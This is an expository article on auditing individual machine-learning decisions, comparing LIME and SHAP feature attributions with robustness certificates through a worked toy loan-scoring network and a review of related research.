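# Robustness certificates and local explanations (LIME, SHAP) as ways to audit a model's decisions

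## Background: what an audit of a single decision asks

Local explanations and robustness certificates are two kinds of evidence about a single decision of a machine-learning model. A local explanation scores how much each feature of the input (such as an applicant's income or a patch of an image) contributed to the model's output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these scores. A robustness certificate proves that the decision stays the same under every change to the input within a stated set. An auditor may want either or both, depending on the complaint that prompted the audit.

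Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, a system or a process. They distinguish internal auditors, who work inside the audited organisation; external auditors, who are independent but under contract to it; and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, who have no contract with it. They also distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which include testing a system on cases that have not yet arisen. An inquiry into one refused loan starts as a retrospective audit, but it becomes partly prospective once the auditor submits altered versions of the application.

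An audit also differs from a test, because a test yields an observation and an auditor has to judge whether the observations support a stated claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require a robustness claim to specify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions under which that behaviour should hold, and the criterion for passing. By that standard, "this model is robust" is too vague to confirm or reject, while "this approval survives any error of up to 0.05 in the reported income" is a proper claim. That claim covers only errors in reported income, since evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another.

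### Scores, decisions and a model to work with

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a neural-network version that has one output number for each label and assigns the input to the label with the largest number. With only two labels, a single number is enough, because only the difference between the two outputs matters. That number is the score, and the label it determines is the decision. A change to the input can lower the score a lot without changing the decision, or change the decision while barely moving the score.

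The examples from here on use one invented lender with one very small model. Its features are income x1, debt x2 and a postcode flag x3, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The flag is 1 for postcodes on the lender's list and 0 for all others, though the formula also accepts values in between. The score is

f = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.1

where ReLU(t), short for rectified linear unit, is the larger of t and 0. The lender approves an application when the score is above zero.

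This is a tiny neural network. Each ReLU term is a hidden node, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is the first node minus the second, minus 0.1. The first node raises the score for income in excess of debt. The second lowers it based on both debt and postcode, since the node is 0 when the postcode flag is 0 and equals the debt when the flag is 1. Scores run from −1.1 to 0.9.

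Applicant A has income 0.8, debt 0.3 and flag 0, written (0.8, 0.3, 0). The first node gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so the score is 0.4. Applicant B, at (0.65, 0.3, 0), differs only in income and scores 0.25. The lender approves both, and an outsider who learns only the decisions cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Local and global claims

A local claim is about one input, or one input and its surroundings, while a global claim is about the model as a whole. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) make this precise by defining a local question as one that takes a model and a particular input, and a global question as one that takes only the model and whose answer must hold for every possible input. For example, "Applicant A would still get the loan with 0.1 more debt" is a local claim. "More debt never raises anyone's score" is a global claim, and it is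 true of the lender's model because neither the first node nor the subtracted penalty can raise the score as debt grows.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a rejected loan as an example of a local question and adds that answers to such questions do not lead to an understanding of the whole system. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, points out that an explanation can match the model's behaviour near one input and be wrong elsewhere, because the features that matter most for that input can differ from those that matter most overall.

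Robustness can also be local or global. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if every input within distance δ of it receives the same label. The two drawbacks they list are that a result at one point may not hold at unchecked points, and that someone has to choose a suitable δ for each point. Their global alternative requires that, for any two inputs in a region that lie within δ of each other, the outputs for each label differ by less than some ε.

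No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary unless the model gives everyone the same answer. An applicant at (0.41, 0.3, 0) scores 0.01 with the lender's model and would lose approval if their income dropped by 0.01. Any lender with a cut-off has applicants like this one, so fragility at a single point is not by itself a defect. The paper's remedy is an extra label for inputs that cannot be certified.

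Global checks also take more computation. In 2017 the solver that Katz and colleagues used could settle local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness for only a few dozen, in part because the global question requires two copies of the network. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that checking point by point also takes appreciable time for each neighbourhood, and that the results still do not cover all inputs. A local claim suits a complaint about one loan, but a proof about applicant A applies to applicant B only if B lies in the set that the proof covers.

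### What the auditor can see

What an auditor can establish depends on access to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some of the values at hidden nodes.
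- White-box access opens the full system, including its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its gradients (how fast the output changes as an input or a weight changes).
- Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

A black-box auditor of the lender could submit (0.8, 0.3, 0) and get back 0.4, or perhaps only the word "approved", while a white-box auditor could read the formula.

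*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of a model's operation, such as its sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, but not the model's weights. Auditors who report grey-box access therefore have to say what they saw.

An auditor's access to a model tends to depend on their institutional position. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams may have full white-box access, while external researchers often have to rely on black-box queries. In *AI Forensics*, the typical black-box investigator is an external regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after the fact. Anyone investigating a loan decision from outside is in roughly the same position.

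Researchers disagree about whether queries are enough for an audit. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. Evidence from queries comes from the system itself, the provider need not reveal proprietary code or data, and the same audit can be run on different kinds of models. Earlier the same year, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access alone is not enough for rigorous audits. One of their reasons is that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

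Suppose an auditor submits ten thousand applications to the lender and every score matches the formula for f. A different model could return the same scores and still decline everyone whose income lies between 0.73121 and 0.73122, provided that none of the test applications fell in that range. An auditor who knew a limit on how fast the score can change could rule out such a range with closely spaced queries, but the limit would have to come from the weights or from the provider. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access does not suffice in every context, so the two papers conflict less than the title of the earlier one might suggest. Cen and Alur set a minimum level of access, and the earlier paper addresses how much more a demanding audit needs.

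### Four questions about one decision

Someone who looks into applicant A's approval could be after any of four things:

1. What moved the score away from a reference case?
2. Could stated changes flip the decision?
3. Which features are enough to fix the decision?
4. Can someone who distrusts the provider check the answer?

A feature attribution describes what moved the score by giving each feature a number. These numbers are relative to a reference case, or baseline. A score of 0.4 is high compared with an applicant who scores −0.1 and low compared with one who scores 0.9, and different features may account for the two gaps. Someone has to choose the baseline, which can be one typical applicant or a set of them.

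Whether changes could flip the decision is a yes-or-no question. An auditor can show that they could by finding one changed application that the lender would decline, but ruling this out takes an argument that covers every application in the perturbation set, the set of changed inputs under consideration. The auditor also chooses this set. An auditor worried about misreported income would let x1 vary a little and keep the other inputs fixed, while one worried about where people live would switch the postcode flag from 0 to 1.

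An audit can answer the question of which features are enough with a set of features. Bassan and colleagues call a set sufficient for an input if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. All three features together are trivially sufficient for applicant A, so smaller sets are more informative. A sufficient set answers "why?", and to answer "why not?" they define a contrastive reason as a set of features that can change the decision when altered. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason. Sufficiency is thus a claim about whether the decision can flip within an unusual perturbation set, where some features stay fixed and the others can take any allowed value.

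The question of checking is more about the evidence than the model. A provider could supply an attribution for the model that scored applicant A or for a different model that never scored anyone, and the two may look the same.

Most of this division has a precedent in research on what users want to know. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a bank of questions that people might ask about an AI product and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. They separate "Why" from "What if", and both from "How to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "How to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction). They match lists of feature contributions to "Why". Rules that guarantee a prediction can also answer "How to still be this". None of their nine categories covers whether the asker can rely on the party that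 supplies the answer, which concerns auditors more than product designers.

### Two lines of research

Two research communities developed methods for these questions while trying to solve different problems. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME in 2016 to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. In their illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, and can compare this with medical knowledge. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near one input, so it only needs to be able to query the original model. In another of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

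*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which was designed to explain the difference between the model's output and a base value, the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features. This closely matches the question of what moved the score. LIME matches it less closely because its numbers describe the model's behaviour around an input, although Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods produce explanations of the same additive form.

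Neural-network verification began with the question of what a network could do on any input in a stated range. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 45 networks of 300 ReLU nodes each. They wanted to know, for example, whether the system would always report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was far enough away. Their solver takes the network's weights and a property and either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, some with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The solver can also check whether small input changes flip a decision, and the team proved some robustness properties of this kind for the aircraft networks.

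The doctor using LIME and the engineer using Reluplex both have access to the real model, but an outside auditor has to consider whether the provider has substituted another. Research on certification and on explanation also stayed largely separate for some years, and *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) still reviews them as distinct topics. It does describe one family of explanation methods that connects them. These methods use logical reasoning to find which features are enough to imply the decision, whereas attribution methods estimate each feature's contribution heuristically.

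## How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP both alter an input, query the model on the altered versions and turn the resulting scores into one number per feature. LIME reports coefficients, while SHAP reports each feature's share of the difference between the input's score and a baseline score, so their numbers for the same feature of the same input can differ in size and even in sign.

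### LIME fits a simple model near the input

For one input, LIME takes four steps:

1. It generates samples, which are altered versions of the input.
2. It queries the model for the score of each sample.
3. It weights each sample by its closeness to the input.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores and reports the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

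explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model under audit, G is the family of simple models to choose from, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear explanations, L is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the samples z. The simple model g takes a simplified description z′ of each sample, such as a list of 1s and 0s recording which words of a text remain. The kernel π turns the distance D between a sample and the input into a weight, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance.

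Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to cap the number of features at K. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they choose features with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen features by least squares. They create samples by removing random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction on a laptop took under 3 seconds for a 1,000-tree random forest and about 10 minutes for the Inception image network.

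A simplified version of LIME samples the three features as plain numbers with a very narrow kernel. For applicant A, at (0.8, 0.3, 0), it gives the coefficients (1, −1, 0). Near A, the first node equals x1 − x2, and the second stays at 0 because x2 + x3 is 0.3 and the node only switches on above 1. The score near A is therefore exactly x1 − x2 − 0.1, and postcode has no effect on it.

Postcode does affect the score further out. A sample at (0.8, 0.3, 1) has x2 + x3 above 1 and scores 0.1, while the line with coefficients (1, −1, 0) predicts 0.4. A straight line cannot bend where the second node switches on, so the whole line tilts once the kernel is wide enough to give such samples noticeable weight. The postcode coefficient falls below zero, and the debt coefficient also shifts because debt feeds the same node. If an auditor varied only the postcode flag, between 0 and 1, the postcode coefficient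 would be −0.3. Real applicants only have flags of 0 or 1, so a zero coefficient for postcode partly reflects the choice to look only at tiny changes.

### Kernel width and bins

LIME has no principled rule for choosing the kernel width. Lundberg and Lee describe its choices of kernel, loss and penalty as heuristic, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that tuning the width is especially hard when there are many features.

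LIME's standard software for tables also discretises the features, which changes what the coefficients mean. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for continuous features. The software splits each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of a training set. For each of 5,000 samples, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The model scores the drawn values, but the linear fit uses only 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each feature where the sample falls in the same bin as the input. A's income coefficient therefore measures how the score differs between incomes inside and outside A's bin, rather than how it changes as income rises.

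The explanation depends only on the bins the input falls into. Suppose the lender's income bins have boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An applicant with an income of 0.95 and A's debt and postcode gets the same explanation as A, apart from sampling noise. Applicant B's income of 0.65 is just as far from A's, but it lies in the next bin down, so B's explanation can differ.

The software also measures closeness in bins. A sample that shares every bin with the input has weight 1, and each mismatch multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a sample that falls in a different bin from the input on every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, regardless of d, which is a loose sense of "local". *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier analysis, gives the default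 as 0.75d, which would be wider still for two or more features. An auditor should therefore record the width the software actually used.

As the kernel gets very wide, each coefficient becomes proportional to the average score of samples in the input's bin minus the average score of all samples. By the same logic, postcode no longer gets a zero for applicant A. Switching the flag from 0 to 1 costs a sample an amount equal to its debt, so if the sampled debts average 0.5, the coefficient for "flag is 0" approaches 0.5. (It is positive because it credits A for being off the lender's list.)

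Garreau and von Luxburg also show that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. With models that divide the input space into blocks, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader. They also show that a coefficient can become zero at particular kernel widths.

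Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking an explanation by reporting how well the simple model fits the samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports this fit for a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. With LIME's default bins turned off, its linear model accounted for a median of 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output across explanations for 120 people, and for less than half of it in a fifth of cases. With the bins on, the median rose to about 62%.

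### SHAP divides a gap in the score

SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the score is the payoff. The rule needs a payoff for every subset S of features, which the value function v(S) supplies: the expected score when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest come from the baseline. With n features, feature i gets

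φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. An equivalent recipe is to start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, note how much each switch changes the score, and average over every possible order.

One possible baseline for applicant A is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which represents someone with middling income and debt from a listed postcode. The lender would decline this person, whose score is −0.6.

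| Features that keep A's values | Application scored | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | −0.6 |
| income | (0.8, 0.5, 1) | −0.3 |
| debt | (0.5, 0.3, 1) | −0.2 |
| postcode | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.1 |
| income, debt | (0.8, 0.3, 1) | 0.1 |
| income, postcode | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.2 |
| debt, postcode | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.1 |
| all three | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 |

Switching income to A's value adds 0.3 in every order. Switching debt adds 0.4 while the flag is still 1, because lower debt then shrinks the postcode penalty as well, but only 0.2 once the flag is 0. Each case covers half of the six orders, so debt averages 0.3. Postcode adds 0.5 if switched before debt and 0.3 if switched after, so it averages 0.4. Income, debt and postcode therefore get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0, the difference between −0.6 and 0.4.

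Lundberg and Lee defend this rule as the only additive attribution with three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers and the baseline score add up to the actual score. Missingness gives zero to any feature absent from the simplified input. Consistency means that a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. However, the uniqueness proof takes the value function as given, so it does not help choose a baseline.

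### The baseline changes the answer

With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0), which differs from the first only in the postcode flag, applicant A's numbers become 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Postcode gets 0 because A and the new baseline have the same flag. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first explains why A outscored someone from a listed postcode, and the second explains why A outscored someone from an unlisted one. A provider that wanted postcode to look harmless could choose the second baseline. For applicant B, who has the same postcode flag as A, the first baseline gives 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4, so postcode gets more than twice as much as income.

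The second baseline also lets us compute A's SHAP values from its LIME coefficients. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the baseline average. The lender's model is linear on every mixture of A and (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the rule applies, and the narrow-kernel LIME coefficients give SHAP values of 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, −1 × −0.2 = 0.2 and 0 × 0 = 0. Debt has a negative LIME coefficient because more debt lowers the score, but a positive SHAP value because A has less debt than the baseline applicant.

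Auditors more often use a set of baseline applicants, called the background data, and average the score over them. Each SHAP value is then the average of the values computed against each baseline. If half the background is at (0.5, 0.5, 1) and half at (0.5, 0.5, 0), A's SHAP values are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2.

With a background set, the value function can be marginal or conditional. A marginal value function fills in the absent features from any background row, even one that differs on the features being kept. A conditional one uses only rows that match the kept values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version and offer the marginal one as an approximation for independent features. The SHAP software that Patel ran uses the marginal version by default.

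The marginal and conditional versions can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Suppose the lender's records also show who owns a home, which the formula ignores. Suppose also that half the background applicants are homeowners identical to A and half are non-owners at (0.5, 0.5, 1). The average score is −0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to divide among the features. The marginal version gives 0.15 to income, 0.15 to debt, 0.2 to postcode and 0 to home ownership. In the conditional version, any one of A's four values shows that the applicant belongs to A's group, so the expected score rises to 0.4 as soon as the first feature is added, whichever it is. Each feature, including home ownership, therefore gets 0.125.

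An auditor who wants to know which features affect the formula's output will prefer the marginal version here. However, it relies on scores for combinations that do not occur in this population, such as A's income with a listed postcode. The conditional version avoids such combinations but credits features for what they reveal about other features. Patel summarises earlier work on whether to be true to the model or true to the data, and notes that neither version is right for every purpose.

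### Exact values are expensive, so most software estimates them

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires v(S) for every subset of features, which is 8 values for the lender's model but over a billion for a model with 30 features. A fast exact method is unlikely to exist for neural networks in general. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact SHAP is #P-hard even for a binarized network with one hidden layer, where weights and activations can each take only two values. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and computer scientists believe the hardest of them have no efficient algorithm.

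The proof uses the fact that SHAP values add up to the score minus the average baseline score. If the score is 1 for approve and 0 for decline, and the baseline is all possible inputs, equally weighted, then the average baseline score is the fraction of all inputs that the network approves. Anyone who could compute the SHAP values quickly could subtract their sum from the score to get this fraction, and so count the approved inputs. A network with one hidden layer can encode a logical formula, which makes this count as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

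*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same sum to show that marginal SHAP is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. These results describe the worst case, so exact computation may still be feasible when there are few features or the model has a convenient structure.

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and sums of trees. It works from each tree's splits and leaves, so it does not need to score every subset of features separately. To use it, an auditor needs access to the trees themselves, not just the ability to query the model.

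KernelSHAP only needs to query the model. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression over all subsets of the n features returns exactly the Shapley values if a subset of size s has weight (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of subsets. The regression has the same form as LIME's, but its weights depend on how many features keep their values instead of on closeness to the input. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times as much weight as a subset of five.

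KernelSHAP also uses the weights to choose which subsets to sample. Musco and Witter (2024) call this choice heuristic in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. Their alternative, LeverageSHAP, picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. They prove that with high probability its regression error is close to the best possible after a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They note that later work proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well. They measured errors on tree models, using TreeSHAP to compute the true values. On census income data, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.060 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 0.004 for LeverageSHAP. The guarantee covers the estimator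 across its random draws, and proving a range for one applicant's SHAP value takes other techniques.

### Two runs can give two explanations

Because the methods sample at random, a second run on the same applicant and model can give different numbers. LIME draws a fresh neighbourhood at each call, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) notes that LIME's coefficients can change in size and even in sign. *Green LIME* (2025) also warns that a feature can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. Drawing more samples helps. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the sample grows, although a narrow kernel may need a very large sample.

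In Patel's census experiment, LIME and KernelSHAP each ranked the 12 features by importance several times for the same person. The median rank correlation between two runs, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.944 for LIME with 5,000 samples and 0.997 for KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets. Age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. LIME ran without its default binning, and the two methods used different numbers of samples, so the figures describe these settings more than the methods in general.

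SHAP looks much less stable when the background data change between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran KernelSHAP with five random draws of 100 background rows. On one credit dataset, with a neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. For one confident refusal in the German credit data, two runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common: credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

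The credit dataset with the 42.9% figure has ten features and therefore 1,024 subsets, exactly the budget the team allowed. The background rows are probably the main source of variation there, although the team does not rule out others.

Feature rankings can change a lot even when the attributions change only slightly. Suppose two-thirds of the lender's background applicants are at (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the rest are at (0.5, 0.5, 0). In a sample of 100 rows with 70 listed postcodes, A's debt gets an attribution of 0.27 and postcode gets 0.28. With 63 listed postcodes, debt gets 0.263 and postcode gets 0.252. No attribution changes by more than 0.03, but postcode drops from second place to third. Hwang and colleagues also found small distances between attributions but frequent changes in the top three features.

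A common remedy is to replace the background with a few cluster centres. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, this made runs agree much better with each other. But on the same credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those computed with the full background, because the compressed background amounts to a different baseline. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. One run over 9,000 applicants took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per applicant, so an auditor with a single disputed decision has time for many repeats.

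### Applying the methods to language models

The word-removal version of LIME can also be applied to language models. An auditor deletes words, sentences or whole documents from the prompt, queries the model again and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP can treat the same pieces as players. Since a language model returns text, the auditor first has to define a score, and a natural choice is the log-probability that the model assigns to one fixed answer. If the provider does not disclose probabilities, the auditor has to sample many answers and count them, which adds further random error.

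Altering the prompt to explain a decision is more complicated when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The auditor can keep the original reasoning fixed or let the model write new reasoning each time. If the reasoning is fixed, a deleted sentence can look irrelevant just because the reasoning repeats it. Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs, as marginal SHAP does, because a prompt with random words missing may be unlike anything users send.

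Splitting a prompt into larger pieces reduces the computation needed to explain an answer, which pushes auditors towards large pieces. At ten evaluations per feature, explaining one answer to a 2,000-word prompt takes 20,000 runs of the model if the prompt is split into single words. Splitting it into 20 paragraphs takes only 200 runs, but the attribution can then no longer single out a word within a paragraph.

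## What a robustness certificate proves

LIME and SHAP both work from a finite number of queries, while a robustness certificate has to cover the whole perturbation set. For a model f, an input x and a perturbation set P(x), the claim is

for every x′ in P(x): decision of f at x′ = decision of f at x

For an approved loan, this holds exactly when the score stays above zero everywhere in P(x). A verifier, the software that searches for the proof, therefore looks for a guaranteed lower limit on the score over P(x).

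The usual perturbation set is a ball of all inputs within distance ε of x. Its shape depends on the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one feature, so every feature can change by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, so a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the others.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness using the true label of x, so an input that the model gets wrong never counts as robust. An auditor of a lender seldom has the true label for an application, but can use the label the model gave at x instead, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) do in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. A certificate based on the model's own label can hold for wrong decisions as well as right ones.

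The maximal safe radius is the largest ε within which the decision never changes. A proof at radius 0.1 shows that this radius is at least 0.1, and a changed decision at distance 0.3 shows that it is at most 0.3. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that computing the maximal safe radius exactly is intractable, so the certified radius is often smaller than the maximal one.

### Certificates for applicants A and B

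The lender's model is small enough to certify by hand. If each of applicant A's features can change by up to e, the score falls fastest when income drops by e and debt rises by e. This takes the first node from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2e, while the second node stays at 0 until e passes 0.35. A's lowest score is therefore 0.4 − 2e, so the approval cannot be reversed for any e below 0.2. Applicant B starts from a score of 0.25, so B's lowest score is 0.25 − 2e and the certificate holds for e below 0.125.

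The limits in ℓ2 distance are about 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B. The nearest application to A that the lender would refuse is (0.6, 0.5, 0), where the score is exactly 0.

If instead only the postcode flag varies, over its whole range from 0 to 1, A's lowest score is 0.1 and B's is −0.05. With a listed postcode, A would still get the loan but B would not. B's first certificate did not show this because it covered flag values only up to 0.125.

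Separate certificates for two kinds of change do not guarantee the decision when both changes happen together. Applicant A keeps the loan if every feature moves by 0.05, and also if only the flag changes to 1. But combining the two changes can move A to (0.75, 0.35, 1), where the score is −0.05 and A loses the loan. If the flag can change freely and income and debt can each move by up to e, A's lowest score is 0.1 − 3e, so the certificate holds only for e below about 0.033.

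### Interval bound propagation

Larger networks need a systematic method, and interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest. It starts with a range for each input feature and computes a range for every node, one layer at a time. If input i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and a node computes z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then

lowest z = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺ lᵢ + wᵢ⁻ uᵢ)

highest z = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺ uᵢ + wᵢ⁻ lᵢ)

where wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range from l to u into a range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The results become the input ranges for the next layer. For applicant A with e = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

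| Stage | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Postcode flag | 0 to 0.1 | – |
| The two nodes before ReLU | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.8 to −0.5 |
| The two nodes after ReLU | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Score | 0.2 to 0.6 | – |

The lower limit of 0.2 matches the true worst case, 0.4 − 2e. IBP is exact for this model because extra debt lowers the score through both nodes, so a single application can be the worst case for both.

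In most networks, a feature raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others. A simple example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x from 0 to 1. The true value is always 0, but IBP gives each term the range 0 to 1 and the difference the range −1 to 1, as if x could be 1 in one term and 0 in the other. The computed range always contains the true one, so a proof by IBP is valid. But the extra width can build up over many layers until the range is too wide to prove anything.

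### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bound propagation, which the CROWN family of methods uses, keeps track of how each node depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a node's value z before ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is just z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Only an unstable node, whose range includes both signs, needs an approximation:

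αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. Combining these lines across the layers gives one linear function of the input features that never exceeds the score. Its minimum over a box is easy to find by setting each feature to whichever end of its range makes the function lower.

When x ranges from 0 to 1, both copies of ReLU(x) equal x, so the difference is 0. When x ranges from −1 to 1, the nodes are unstable. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and α = 1/2 gives the lower line x/2, so the difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2. IBP still gives −1 to 1. The choice of α affects how tight the limits are, so the α,β-CROWN verifier searches for good values by gradient ascent.

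Branch and bound removes the remaining error by dividing the problem into cases. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes both copies 0 in one half and x in the other, so their difference is exactly 0 in both halves. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier can split either an input range or an unstable node, and that splitting inputs works less well for large inputs such as images. Each split node can double the number of cases, so splitting 30 unstable nodes could produce over a billion cases.

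A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one also settles every claim, given enough time. IBP and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete. Neither could prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) stays above −0.25 for x from −1 to 1, even though it always equals 0. Branch and bound can settle every such question for a ReLU network, but verification is NP-hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this is why verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete. An answer of "unknown" means that the method was too imprecise or ran out of time, so it gives an auditor no evidence that the decision is fragile.

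Another method takes less computation. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. Tobler and colleagues multiply the limits for each layer to get one for the whole network. ReLU cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so it does not increase the product. In the lender's network, the limits are √3 for the first layer and √2 for the second, which gives √6, or about 2.45. Dividing A's score by this constant gives a certified radius of 0.163, well below the true radius of 0.283. The constant covers the whole input space, including areas far from A where the score changes faster. But the lender computes it only once and can then certify each new applicant with a single division.

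### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only queries, so it suits models whose size or structure defeats the other methods. It builds a new classifier out of the original one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, collects the original model's decisions and returns the most common one. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and p is the probability of the more common of two decisions. The smoothed decision then stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

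R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that no larger radius is possible if p is the only thing known about the model. The worst case is a model with a flat boundary, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. Its boundary lies exactly R away from the input, and moving the input there brings the probability of approval down to one half.

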